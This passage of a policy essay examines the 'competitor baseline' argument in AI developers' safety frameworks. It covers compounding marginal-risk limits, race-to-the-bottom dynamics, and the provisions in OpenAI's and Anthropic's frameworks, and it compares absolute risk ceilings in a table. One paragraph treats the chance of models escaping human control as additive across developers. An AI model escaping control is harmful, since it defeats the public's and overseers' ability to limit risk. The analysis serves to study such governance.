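Lowering the safeguards must also leave the total risk about the same. For misuse, this requires that attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The last condition seems especially doubtful, since two models may be good at different parts of an attack.

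The argument is weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot that does the same puts a new group of users at risk. The argument is weaker still for models that might escape human control. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

So the competitor baseline is defensible only in the narrow set of cases where a dangerous capability is already freely available and a second source adds nothing. None of the frameworks explained how the company would tell whether it was in such a case.

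### Eight small steps

Even a developer who measures marginal risk perfectly can contribute to a large increase in total risk. Suppose a limit allows each new model to add up to 10% to the risk left by the one before. If eight models in a row each add the full 10%, the total rises to 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14 times its starting level. Four developers who each released two models a year would reach that level in a year without any release exceeding the limit.

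Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, a race to the bottom, in which one reckless developer sets a new baseline and the others drop their safeguards all at once. They point out that an airline could hardly ask its regulator for permission to cut safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. The standard in the UN rules is a careful driver, and it stays the same when another manufacturer's cars start crashing.

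OpenAI's framework guarded against this by requiring the company to confirm rigorously that the other system existed, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own share, and to press the US government to act.

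Public announcements are useful because they let outsiders count the steps. Staying ahead of the worst developer is a weak protection by itself. Suppose one company's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. The first company could drop to 60% and still be ahead, while letting through 40 times as many dangerous requests as before. Protection would then depend on the company's judgement that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased.

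A baseline fixed at a certain date, such as the tools available in 2023, would stop the increases from compounding. It would not stop them from adding up. An absolute ceiling on total risk would, as this comparison shows for a ceiling set 50% above the starting level:

| Rule for each new model | Increase after four models | Increase after eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% more than the last total | 46% | 114% |
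| Up to 10% of the starting level | 40% | 80% |
| Up to 10% more than the last total, with a ceiling | 46% | 50% at most |

The ceiling is the only one of these rules that limits the total risk to the public, but it is also the hardest to apply because someone has to estimate that total. Developers can avoid making this estimate when they use marginal risk. The estimate would probably have to come from expert judgement and tests of what the models can do, and it would be rough.

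A ceiling on total risk also raises a question of fairness. If four careless developers have used up nearly all the risk it allows, the fifth can't release its model even if it is the most careful of the five. No developer can solve this alone, because none can make the others strengthen their safeguards. A regulator could, if it had the power to reopen earlier approvals when the total got too high. Without such a regulator, a developer can still publish its estimate of the total next to the risk its own model adds, so that readers don't mistake a small addition to a dangerous total for a safe release.
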